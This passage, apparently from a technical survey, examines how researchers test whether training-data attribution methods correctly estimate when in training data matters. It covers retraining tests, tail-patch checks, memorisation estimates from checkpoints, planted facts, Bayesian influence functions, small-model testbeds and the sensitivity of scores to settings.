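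Zhang and colleagues' other retraining test comes closer to testing a claim about timing. They divided a training run on CelebA into ten stages and scored each for its effect on the model's tendency to respond to gender, a shortcut that arises because gender correlates with hair colour in the photographs. Skipping the two stages with the highest scores reduced the log-likelihood of gender labels by 0.113, and skipping the stage with the lowest score raised it by 0.086. This result and a similar one on CivilComments show that the sign of an extreme score can be trusted in these small runs. They did not test the seven stages with scores in between.

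When a pipeline has few stages, estimating each stage's effect may take more compute than retraining. For $N$ equal stages, skipping each in turn and repeating the stages after it takes $(N-1)/2$ full runs, or one full run for three stages. In Zhang and colleagues' largest language-model benchmark, recording the gradients and computing the scores took 1.6 times as long as ordinary training, so retraining would have been quicker for up to four stages. For the larger of their two image classifiers, the extra time was almost seven training runs, so the break-even point is about 15 stages. The estimator is therefore most useful for searching through many short candidate stages. An auditor who only needs to compare pretraining with two rounds of fine-tuning should retrain if the data and hardware are available.

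### Comparing the two designs

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they removed | Random 1% of the text in a window | Every update in a stage |
| Which run they changed | A new branch | The original pipeline |
| When they took the readout | End of the window | End of training |
| What they correlated | Sets of data, for one query | Test points, for one stage |
| Retraining runs per correlation | 48 | At most 1 |

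Lee and colleagues have the stronger evidence that an estimator can predict the effects of changing the data, because they computed each correlation from 48 separate interventions. That evidence covers about 100 steps of smooth training and the loss at the end of them. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a period on the finished model, which a developer or auditor would more often want to know, but they made only one intervention per stage and could not tell which data in the stage were responsible.

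An experiment could combine the two by removing random sets of data from one stage and taking the readout after a later stage. Bae and colleagues did this with image classifiers, always removing data from the first of two stages. Liu and colleagues did something similar over two rounds of reinforcement learning. Their best LDS was about 0.22, far below the 0.99 in the short windows, but the figures are not directly comparable because the reinforcement learner also collected new data.

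Neither of the 2026 designs measures whether an estimator ranks periods correctly for the same data and the same query. Zhang and colleagues could check this in part without further training. Their retrained models already provide a measured effect for each of three stages on every test point, so they could count how often the AA-Score ranks the three correctly. Lee and colleagues have released their block scores and the measured changes for all 48 removals in each window, so anyone can check whether the predicted effect sizes are as accurate in the last window as in the first, though only for effects at the end of each window.

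## Checks that avoid retraining

Attribution methods now run on models far too large to retrain many times. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, scored 3.8 million training examples for a language model with 70 billion parameters, which they lacked the resources to train even once. At this scale, researchers rely on checks that use saved checkpoints or data planted before training. Unlike the error proxy of Deng and colleagues, these checks use real measurements, but they usually don't measure the effect that a claim about timing predicts.

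### One more step of training

The most common check of this kind is the tail-patch, which adds data at the end of training instead of removing data from the middle. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on web text and gave it 5,415 factual prompts, such as one about which country Carleton College is in. For each prompt, an attribution method picks the ten examples with the highest scores. For each example, the evaluator loads the final checkpoint, takes one training step on that example with the original settings, and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. The tail-patch score is the average change over the ten examples and all the prompts.

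Li and colleagues put all the top examples into one batch and took a single step, which is quicker. They set the learning rate by hand because the original settings were meant for much larger batches than they could run. They used eight examples for a 7-billion-parameter model and 48 for a 70-billion-parameter one, so scores are comparable only between methods tested on the same model. Their method, which compresses stored gradients to make room for more detailed ones, scored up to 0.99% on the smaller model, against 0.55% for LoGRA.

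Li and colleagues checked whether the tail-patch is a fair substitute for retraining by applying both tests to GPT-2, which is small enough to retrain on 100 random halves of the data with five seeds each. Methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, and the relationship was nearly linear. The exception was representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them match its activations on the query. Its LDS was only 0.01. They suspect that it departs from the trend because it does not use gradients, while a tail-patch is a gradient step.

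If that is right, the good agreement among the other methods is less reassuring than it looks. They all compare gradients at the final checkpoint, and some of the points are the same method at different levels of compression. The tail-patch can evidently detect a loss of precision within this family. It is unknown whether it would correctly rank a method that uses the whole training run, such as MAGIC, against one that uses only the final model. Agreement with the LDS is also no evidence that the tail-patch can test timing, because the LDS itself cannot.

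### Why the last checkpoint is a poor witness

For a small learning rate $\eta$, a plain gradient step on example $z$ at the final parameters $\theta_T$ changes the loss on query $z_q$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T,z_q)^{\top}\nabla\ell(\theta_T,z)$$

Unlike the unrolled-influence formula, this does not depend on the step at which the model used the example, so the tail-patch score is time-blind.

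The model may also have little left to learn from the example. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and a step on a document that states the fact raises $\theta$ by $1-p$. The step raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.62, but from 0.99 to only 0.9901, a change more than a thousand times smaller. A document that taught the model a fact early in training can therefore look irrelevant at the end. Chang and colleagues found that, for the most common facts, fewer of the top-ranked examples stated the fact or mentioned the people and places in it. They suggest that the model had learned these facts early, leaving only small gradients at the final checkpoint.

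An evaluator could repeat the tail-patch at every saved checkpoint, using the learning rate and optimizer state from that point in the run. Tuning the learning rate separately for each checkpoint would make the results incomparable. This would measure how much the model could have learned from the example at each time, which is close to TSLOO with the readout taken immediately after the step. It would be a reasonable test of claims about when a model is receptive to some kind of data. It would not show how much of that learning survived until the end of training, which can be little, as Speck and Shepard found with their planted passages.

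One step may also be too few. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found that a model's loss on a batch kept falling for about 25 steps after the model had trained on it, and they attributed this to the optimizer's momentum. Continuing training for 25 steps, with and without the example, would capture this delayed effect and still take very little compute.

### Comparing trained and held-out text over time

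Saved checkpoints can also show how the data a model did train on affected it. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) estimated how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text at a particular step. They had only one training run, so they could not compare the model with one that had not trained on the text. Instead, they used a method from economics that estimates the effect of a policy by comparing how places with and without it changed over the same period.

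Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of texts that the model used at step $g$, and let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the average for held-out texts. Higher values mean better predictions. The difference-in-differences estimator is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

The first bracket is the improvement on the trained texts since just before the model used them, and the second is the improvement on held-out texts over the same period. With invented numbers:

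| | Just before step $g$ | Just after | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained texts | −2.90 | −2.78 | −2.45 |
| Held-out texts | −3.00 | −2.95 | −2.57 |
| Estimated effect | | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The trained texts improved by 0.12 at first, but the held-out texts also improved by 0.05, so the effect of training on them was 0.07. By the end, the two improvements were 0.45 and 0.43, so the effect had shrunk to 0.02. Comparing the two groups only at the end would have given 0.12, because the trained texts were easier from the start.

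The estimate is right only if both groups of texts would have improved equally had the model trained on neither, an assumption known as parallel trends. If the trained texts contained more computer code and the model was getting better at code unusually fast, those texts might have improved by 0.45 anyway, and the true effect would be zero. Parallel trends holds on average when a developer shuffles the data before training. It is much more doubtful when the data change from stage to stage, which is when people most want to know about timing. An evaluator would then need held-out text from the same source as each stage. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before the training happens.

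Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of public language models with up to 12 billion parameters and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. They sampled 100 sequences from each interval between checkpoints, about 14,300 in all, plus 2,000 held-out sequences. They then computed every sequence's likelihood at 96 checkpoints covering the first pass through the data, which requires no training. This produces a grid of effects, with a row for each interval in which the model trained on the sampled sequences and a column for each later checkpoint.

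The immediate effect was larger early in training and followed the learning rate. Much of it then faded, and the rest was roughly stable after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the first pass, the effect was largest for the last intervals and no longer statistically significant for many others. Larger models memorised more and for longer, but the pattern over time was similar enough across sizes that results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the largest. This suggests that developers who want to use some data without the model memorising it should put it early in training.

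The grid describes one run, so it addresses the fixed-run target. It could also serve as ground truth for testing an estimator that produces scores at intermediate checkpoints, as data value embedding does. The evaluator would average the predicted effect of each interval's texts on their own likelihood and correlate these averages with the grid. This would compare different windows, which the published retraining tests mostly do not. But a formula that used only the learning rate and the number of steps since the model trained on the texts might also do well, and an estimator would have to beat it.

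The larger limitation is that the grid contains only the average effect of texts on the model's predictions of those same texts. It does not show the effect of individual documents, or which data made a model good at arithmetic or biased against a group. Every part of the run may have affected the model's response to a query about arithmetic, so there is no earlier period without treatment and no similar unaffected query to use for comparison.

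### Planting facts with known sources

If researchers invent a fact and put it in a few training documents, they know in advance where the model learned it. For models that are too large to retrain, Quirke and colleagues include in *Bergson* a set of synthetic facts and a command that tests whether an attribution method can find the documents that entail each one. The command measures the share of correct documents found among the top $k$ and the mean reciprocal rank. If the highest-ranked correct document is first for one query and fourth for another, the mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 0.625.

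A method can do well on recall tests without using any information about the model. Chang and colleagues compared their gradient-based method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard keyword search, on all 365 million passages of the training data. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 against 0.338. But a tail-patch on the passages it found raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.83%, against 2.11% for TrackStar's. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised it by less than TrackStar's choices, 0.52% against 0.90%. Some of this gap arises because a tail-patch is a gradient step, which favours gradient-based methods. Still, the result agrees with what Park and colleagues found by retraining, that the text that best supports an answer need not be the text that caused it. Recall tests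 are useful for catching a broken implementation, but they are weak evidence about influence and no evidence about timing, since keyword search does well on them without using the order in which the model was trained on the passages.

A model can learn invented facts only from the documents that contain them. *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying* (2025) contains documents about fictional events, written to resemble web pages, and questions about those events. The questions are important for testing behaviour because a model can repeat a document word for word and still fail to answer a question about it. To test timing, researchers have to add such documents at known training steps and then measure what the model retains.

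Bordt and Pawelczyk have come closest to avoiding retraining at scale. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8% of the data to run ten experiments at once. They compared it with OLMo-2-1B, a public model with the same initial parameters, the same learning rates, and the same batches except for the altered data. This still counts as retraining, but the ten experiments needed only one new run, which took 15 days on eight processors.

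Several of the experiments concern timing:

- They replaced a whole batch at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through training. In the three cases they plot, the loss on the batch dropped sharply and then drifted back to the level of the model that had never seen it.
- They inserted answers to benchmark questions early in the run. After about five-sevenths of training had passed, questions repeated 144 times still showed an effect, while those repeated 12 or 36 times did not.
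- Every 1,000 steps they added a faint random pattern to the model's internal representation of some of the text. The later patterns were easier to detect in the finished model, which fits the recency that Lesci and colleagues found.

In the benchmark experiment, questions repeated only four times also showed a significant effect, although those repeated 12 or 36 times did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start. Measuring each group before the insertion, as difference-in-differences does, would help to remove such a bias.

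Experiments that share a training run may affect one another. To test for this beforehand, the researchers started from an intermediate checkpoint, trained for a few steps with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the total, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects between their experiments. The test can detect such effects, since training on the answers to one science benchmark raised accuracy on a related one by 6.2 percentage points. But because the test covers only a few steps from one checkpoint, it cannot rule out interactions between data planted early and data planted late.

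One experiment is less suitable for replay because its later data depended on the model, as in reinforcement learning. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm checked how well the model knew some fictional facts and adjusted how often those facts appeared. The researchers also inserted a different set of about 104 million tokens in each tenth of the run for another research group. These sets may be the most useful material for a windowed benchmark, though the researchers did not analyse them. They have released the data changes and the checkpoints, so anyone can measure how well the model predicts each set.

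Planted facts would also let evaluators use difference-in-differences to measure effects on behaviour. An evaluator would write several hundred fictional facts, randomly assign each to one training window, and keep some out of training altogether. The evaluator would then measure the likelihood of the correct answer to a question about each fact, using the unplanted facts as the comparison group. Random assignment makes parallel trends plausible. The estimator being tested would have to predict how the average effect on the answers depends on the window, which a score that ignores time could not do. Nobody appears to have published a design of this kind, and it would cover only isolated facts, which may behave differently from a skill learned from thousands of documents.

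### Distance to the finished model

A different approach does without queries. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, define the contribution of a batch as how much closer its update brings the parameters to where they finally end up:

$$\text{Cont}(B_t)=\|\theta_T-\theta_t\|^2-\|\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

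The contributions of all batches add up to the full squared distance between the first and last parameters. To divide a batch's contribution among its examples, the researchers treat training as plain gradient descent, although the models used Adam, and treat the parameters as fixed between checkpoints. They checked the second approximation by retraining a 70-million-parameter model over three short intervals. The rank correlation between approximate and exact scores was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

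They applied the measure to 18 versions of Pythia. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Examples that moved the model away from its final parameters were rare at first but made up 8 to 10% near the end. Literary text was relatively prominent among the high contributors early in training, and text about science and computing became so later. The shift appeared in models of different sizes and with different seeds, so it is probably a real feature of how these models train.

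An update can move the parameters much closer to their final values, and so have a large contribution, without affecting behaviour. Suppose training moves a model's two parameters from (0, 0) to (1, 10), and the query's loss depends only on the first. An update that moves the second parameter from 0 to 5 reduces the squared distance to the final values from 101 to 26, a contribution of 75, but leaves the loss unchanged. An update that moves the first parameter from 0 to 1 contributes only 1, yet it accounts for the entire improvement in loss. Speck and Shepard's experiment suggests that real networks also have many directions in parameter space that hardly affect a given query.

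The formula also treats the final parameters as a fixed destination, even though leaving out a batch would change them, so the measure is not a counterfactual. Nishida and colleagues found that using the checkpoint at step 140,000 as the destination barely changed the rankings, while using much earlier checkpoints changed them greatly. They also scored the same examples by how well their gradients matched those of text from particular subjects. With these scores, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently, and the results depended on the subject chosen.

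Which period of training matters most in Pythia models depends on the measure. Measured by distance in parameter space, the middle of training contributes most. Wang and colleagues' scores for the final loss, from a much shorter run, were lowest in the middle, and memorisation is strongest for the last data the model saw. These results are compatible because the first concerns parameters, the second loss on other text, and the third loss on the training text itself. Testing whether the shift towards science affects what a model can do would require training one model without science text in an early window and another without it in a late window, then testing both on science questions.

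## Small models as testbeds

Training one model without science text in an early window and another without it in a late window is much more practical with small models, because the compute for a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. At a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 400 times as much compute as one with 50 million. The compute for one run of the larger model could instead train the smaller one with 100 different choices of which text to leave out and when, using four random seeds for each.

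One machine can also replay a small model's training run exactly, and the evaluator can store a checkpoint for every step. The evaluator can write all the training data and so know where each fact came from, as in the synthetic arithmetic models. For the simplest networks, the evaluator can calculate the right answer mathematically, without retraining.

### A network with a known timetable

Lee and colleagues chose the linear network in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* for this last reason. Its eight inputs represent living things, and its 15 outputs represent their features. It has two layers of weights with 50 units between them and no nonlinearity, so it is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of the two layers. Training starts from weights close to zero and lasts 10,000 epochs. Every step uses all eight examples, so there is no data order to control.

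The eight things form a family tree. If each branch and each leaf contributes one feature, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 features, and each living thing has four of them. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into independent parts, then separates the data into distinctions such as animals versus plants. Each distinction has a strength $s$ in the data, and the network's own version of it grows as

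$$g(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/g_0}$$

where $g_0$ is its strength at the start and $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. It is half learned at time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/g_0-1)$. The following times, in units of $\tau$, are a calculation for illustration with two invented starting strengths:

| What the network learns | $s$ | Half learned, $g_0=0.00001$ | Half learned, $g_0=0.001$ |
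|---|---|---|---|
| What all eight share | 3.87 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Animals versus plants | 2.65 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Mammals versus birds | 1.73 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Dog versus cat | 1.00 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

The network learns broad distinctions first and fine ones last. Lee and colleagues used this timing to derive the influence of each example. Giving the dog slightly more weight changes the strengths $s$ and slightly rotates the distinctions. Putting the changed values into the formula for $g(t)$ gives the change in the loss on the cat at every moment of training.

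### Bayesian influence functions

The estimator under test in that paper does not use the timetable. It starts from a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters that favours those with a low loss. If example $i$ has weight $\beta_i$ and loss $\ell_i(w)$ at parameters $w$, the posterior is proportional to a prior distribution times $\exp(-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(w))$. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) of example $i$ on example $j$ is the rate at which the average loss on $j$ changes as $i$ gains weight:

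$$\text{BIF}(i,j)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_i}\mathbb{E}[\ell_j(w)]\Big|_{\beta=1}=-\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\ell_j(w)\big)$$

The covariance appears because extra weight on the dog makes parameters with a high loss on the dog less probable. If those parameters also have a high loss on the cat, the average loss on the cat falls. Suppose three sampled sets of parameters have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the dog and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the cat. The covariance is 0.04 and the BIF is −0.04. A negative BIF means the example is helpful, and here a 10% increase in the dog's weight should lower the average loss on the cat by about 0.004.

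*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the calculation local, so that it applies to one checkpoint of a neural network. A sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes many small gradient steps with random noise added, while another term pulls it back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is the covariance of the losses over these steps. Unlike classical influence functions, the method doesn't require an inverse Hessian, which does not exist when some directions in parameter space leave the loss unchanged. It also requires no preparation before the first query, but each query takes more computation, so it suits a small set of examples and many checkpoints.

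A local BIF estimates which data matter at the current checkpoint. It does not account for later training steps, so different data may turn out to have mattered by the end of training.

Lee and colleagues predicted from theory that this influence should peak and change sign. Suppose the posterior is moving from one kind of solution, $U$, to another, $V$, and currently gives them probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance then contains the extra term

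$$\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ within solution $U$. If the move lowers the loss on $i$ by 0.4 and on $j$ by 0.3, the term is 0.03 when the two solutions are equally likely and 0.011 when one has a probability of 90%. If the move helps one example and hurts the other, the term is negative and can outweigh the rest of the covariance. The argument concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues name the missing link to ordinary gradient training as their main theoretical gap.

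### Comparing the estimate with removal

The linear network made it possible to compare the BIF with the derived influence and with the effects of complete and brief removals. Setting the dog's inputs and outputs to zero removed it, because a linear network then has zero loss and zero gradient on that example. The other seven examples kept their usual weight.

The first three measures produced similar curves. Training on the dog first helps the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals and the network is separating animals from plants. It later hurts, when the network has to separate mammals from birds. It hurts learning about the pine from the first phase. The dog's influence on each group peaked at about the time the network's internal representations of that group and the dog moved apart. A damped version of the classical influence function, computed at each checkpoint,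 showed the same general pattern, so the sign changes are not specific to the Bayesian method.

The brief removals described earlier also did the most damage to learning about the cat when the BIF rated the dog as most helpful. They took only about 50 short interventions, which need very little compute for a network of this size.

The agreement is good evidence that influence can change sign for reasons that mathematics can explain. It is weaker evidence that the estimator is accurate, because of how the researchers chose its settings. The derived curve also describes a 10% reduction in the weight given to the dog, so it can confirm the shape of the effect but not how large the effect of full removal would be.

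The network is also limited as a benchmark because it eventually learns all eight examples perfectly, including the cat. If the dog is removed for 100 early epochs and then returned, the network has time to catch up, so the final loss on the cat should be close to zero whichever early window the evaluator chose. The testbed therefore captures how the usefulness of examples changes during training, but it has almost no lasting effects to predict. An evaluator interested in the finished model would need held-out queries and a network that cannot fit all its training examples.

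### What the language-model experiments tested

The same paper applies the BIF to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and groups tokens by their role in the text. Very early in training, learning to predict opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but the influence soon changed sign. Influence among tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to strengthen at about step 128 and peaked at around step 30,000. A model can complete such patterns by induction, predicting B after A because B followed A earlier. Lee and colleagues did not retrain the model with any of these tokens removed, so they had no measured effect to compare with their influence estimates for Pythia.

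They also trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. Influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the network formed induction heads, the parts that carry out this copying. The heads' own scores began to rise slightly earlier. The BIF can therefore help locate a transition, but it did not detect this one in advance.

In one further experiment, the researchers did intervene in training. They trained a 3-million-parameter model for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. They list six windows, starting at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, but mention five runs. All runs used the same initial parameters and data order. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming properly. It made little difference in the window starting at step 2,000. In later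 windows it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000 compared with about 7,000 in the unmodified run.

These results matched the BIF, which became more negative over the same period. But the BIF fell fairly steadily through the first 6,000 steps, so ranking later windows higher would have given nearly the same order. Testing a window after the heads had formed and running several seeds would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also increased the weight of data instead of removing it, and measured an internal mechanism instead of the loss on a query. It shows that timing can matter a great deal in a small language model, but it is only a first test of whether the BIF predicts when data matters most.

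### What other testbeds preserve

| Testbed | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network | Stages in a known order, exact influence | Text, held-out queries, lasting effects |
| Small image classifiers | Complete training from random parameters, many epochs | Text and, usually, changes of data between stages |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on text | A real language model, the usual optimizer | The period when basic abilities form |
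| 50-million-parameter pretraining | Varied web text, learning from scratch | Large-model abilities, so far also separate windows |

Small image classifiers are the easiest models to use for a large retraining bank, and an evaluator can create training stages by changing the data, as Bae and colleagues did with rotated digits. Their main drawback is the seed noise that Vary and colleagues measured. Fine-tuning has less of this noise and uses real text, but it starts from a model that can already write, and early and late periods can differ little in runs as short as those of Deng and colleagues.

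In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) used a model with 50 million parameters to test attribution in pretraining itself. They retrained it on different subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text and measured its loss on five sets of questions. They say they chose this size for the evaluation, which requires rebuilding every baseline and retraining on every subset with the same recipe, and that the method can run on larger models.

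The new estimator adds up the relevance scores of the examples in a subset, then adjusts the total for how much those examples resemble one another. Its rank correlation with the retrained results averaged 0.36 over the five tasks, compared with 0.17 for TracIn, 0.12 for TRAK and 0.05 for keyword search. Without the adjustment, it scored only 0.09, so additive scores seem to be a poor fit for this kind of pretraining.

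These figures compare predicted and measured results for whole tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the correlation was 0.42 for the whole task but 0.22 when calculated for each question and averaged. To check for seed noise, Min and colleagues retrained on 30 of the 50 SciQ subsets with three seeds. Their method scored 0.41 and TRAK 0.24, with standard deviations of about 0.04 between seeds. Retraining noise is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods, although the subsets were the same each time.

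The effect of the adjustment depended on how much data was removed. It raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.50 when the subsets kept half the SciQ training pool, but made no difference when they kept 99%, where the correlation was 0.21 with or without it. Interactions may likewise matter less for masks that remove data from one short window.

All the subsets were drawn from the whole pool, so the test does not measure the effect of timing. An evaluator could adapt it by fixing the order of the documents and removing groups of documents from chosen training windows. This testbed would come closer than the others in the table to the questions people ask about large language models.

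### Rankings of data across model sizes

The best evidence that small models can stand in for large ones comes from comparisons of training datasets. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The datasets ranked in much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. This held even on some tasks where the small models' answers were no better than guessing, because loss can improve before accuracy does.

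At 40 million parameters, the agreement was poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering sets, but remained high on the other four. The ten datasets included single sources, such as Wikipedia, that differ a lot from one another, so choosing between two similar web collections may be harder.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested attribution scores across sizes, using image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on small networks and used them to predict the results of retraining the largest network on random subsets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller. This is direct evidence that one estimator's scores can carry over from small networks to large ones. But an LDS of 0.21 is already low, and the researchers note that a more accurate estimator might lose more.

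A selection of training text made with one model can also work for models of other sizes. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used influence functions to find the 2% of training tokens that contributed most to toxic language, then trained new models with a penalty for predicting those tokens. They repeated this with models of 160 million to about 1 billion parameters, using each model's selection to train the others. They measured toxicity as the highest score among 25 completions of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Changing the model used for selection changed this score by at most 0.044, while the full method lowered it from 0.585 to 0.118 in Pythia-1B.

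Coalson and colleagues also describe the differences in fluency as minimal, but the largest change in perplexity was 2.7, which is not small compared with the 3.5 that the method added to the perplexity of Pythia-1B. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out another limit, which is that every model trained on the same text with the same tokens marked. The test therefore does not show whether the property that made those tokens harmful would identify harmful tokens in a new collection. It is also easier to pass than an LDS test, since two quite different selections of toxic text could work equally well.

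These successes involve whole datasets, large selections or the combined effect of thousands of examples. In *MathaMAGICal*, rankings of individual text blocks hardly agreed even between runs of the same size, so they are unlikely to agree between runs of different sizes.

### When small models mislead

A ranking of datasets can depend on the learning rate as much as on the data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data. At the usual learning rates, the rankings from small models had a correlation below 0.75 with those from a larger model whose settings the researchers tuned separately for each dataset. In one comparison, slightly raising the learning rate reversed the order of a web dataset and a version of it with more duplicates removed.

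They explain the reversals with the change in validation loss after one step on a dataset with gradient $g$:

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}^{\top}g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}\mathbf{H}g$$

Suppose training at learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss by $-3\eta+10\eta^2$ on dataset A and $-2\eta+2\eta^2$ on dataset B. At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.20 and B by 0.18. At 0.15, A lowers it by 0.225 and B by 0.255, so the ranking flips. At very small rates, only the first term matters. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate, which raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three types of small model they tried.

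That remedy would be a bad one for a benchmark of timing, because it makes datasets easier to compare by suppressing the effects that a windowed test is meant to measure. If the learning rate is so small that the model barely changes, an example has almost the same gradient early and late in training, so moving it makes almost no difference. Wang and colleagues studied only single-pass training and left planned data orders to future work.

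How well small runs predict the better training data also depends on the test. *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) measures this with models trained on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Predicting results on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions, took much less compute than predicting results on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text. Results on SocialIQA, which concerns social situations, were hard to predict at every size. Wang and colleagues object that *DataDecide* uses the same training settings for all the text collections, so some of its rankings may also depend on those settings.

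Sometimes a large model needs different data from a small one. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, found that small models learned more from worked answers to which they already assigned high probability, while large models could gain more from low-probability ones. In such a case, tuning the small model more carefully would not make it a reliable guide to the data the large model needs.

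### Timing across model sizes

None of these experiments tests whether the same data matter at the same point in training for small and large models. The result from Dang and colleagues gives reason to doubt it, because unlikely answers may need longer training before they help the large model. Matlin and colleagues argue more generally that the value of data depends on the current checkpoint, the rest of the data and the remaining training budget, all of which usually change with scale.

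An evaluator also has to decide how to match points in training between models. Two models at step 2,000 may have seen different amounts of text, and two models halfway through training may have learned different things. In the linear network, raising the starting strength from 0.00001 to 0.001 makes the network learn every distinction 35 to 40% sooner, but in the same order. If larger models differ from small ones in a similar way, a claim such as "worked examples matter before the skill appears" could hold for both even when a claim about step 2,000 does not. Training windows placed by accuracy, as in *MathaMAGICal*, are suited to testing the first kind of claim.

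Lesci and colleagues found a memorisation pattern in Pythia models of different sizes. This is the closest thing to evidence of transfer, but it does not cover which training data produce a skill or a bias.

To test whether timing transfers between model sizes, an evaluator could remove the same categories of data from matching training windows at two or three sizes and compare how the windows rank by their effect on behaviour for each category.

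### Rankings of estimators across model sizes

A benchmark on small models is mainly useful if the estimator that performs best on them also performs best on large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues followed only one estimator across sizes, so their study can't show whether this holds. Deng and colleagues found that AdamW-influence won at every size they tried, which is consistent with it holding, but they compared only two closely related formulas. The ranking of the two reversed with a different optimizer, so matching the large model's optimizer may matter more than matching its size.

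Even at one model size, the ranking of methods can change from task to task. In the tests by Min and colleagues, TracIn beat TRAK on three tasks and lost on two. They also used GRASP to choose training data for a model with 1 billion parameters. Its loss on held-out web text was 2.942, compared with 2.964 when the data was chosen at random. They state that this result does not measure how accurate the scores are at that size.

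A few well-chosen large runs could still check the result of a small-model benchmark. For example, if two estimators computed on the large model disagree about whether a category of data matters more in an early or a late window, the evaluator could retrain that model twice, removing the category from the early window in one run and from the late window in the other. Two runs would be too few for a correlation, but if they used the same seed and the effect were large enough, they could show which estimator was right about that category.

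## Keeping methods from being tuned to the benchmark

Comparing two estimators requires choosing their settings and a training recipe, and either choice can raise a score without improving the attributions. If a developer picks an estimator's settings using the masks that later score it, the settings will partly fit the quirks of those masks. If the evaluator picks a recipe in which the estimator's assumptions happen to hold, the score may be repeatable but reflect a kind of training that few people use. Testing on new masks would expose the first problem but not the second, so a benchmark needs separate protection against each.

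### How far scores move

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGRA on three testbeds and computed each LDS from 50 retrained models. One setting was damping, a constant added to the Hessian, or to a substitute for it, so that nearly flat directions do not dominate the inverse. The table combines some of their results with those of other retraining tests.

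| Choice | Change | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | 0.0001 to 0.01 | LDS of one influence function triples | Wang and colleagues |
| Checkpoint | Scores computed at epoch 5 | Best choice on MNIST, poor on CIFAR-2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Window length | 100 to 400 steps | From 0.57–0.94 to −0.08 | Lee and colleagues |
| Batch size | 512 to 64 blocks | From 0.97–0.99 to 0.08 | Lee and colleagues |
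| Constant under the root in Adam | 0.000001 to 0 | From 0.96 to no finite scores | Lee and colleagues |
| Query | Eight queries in one window | Between 0.777 and 0.960 | Lee and colleagues |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.00001 | From 0.205 to 0.786 | Deng and colleagues |

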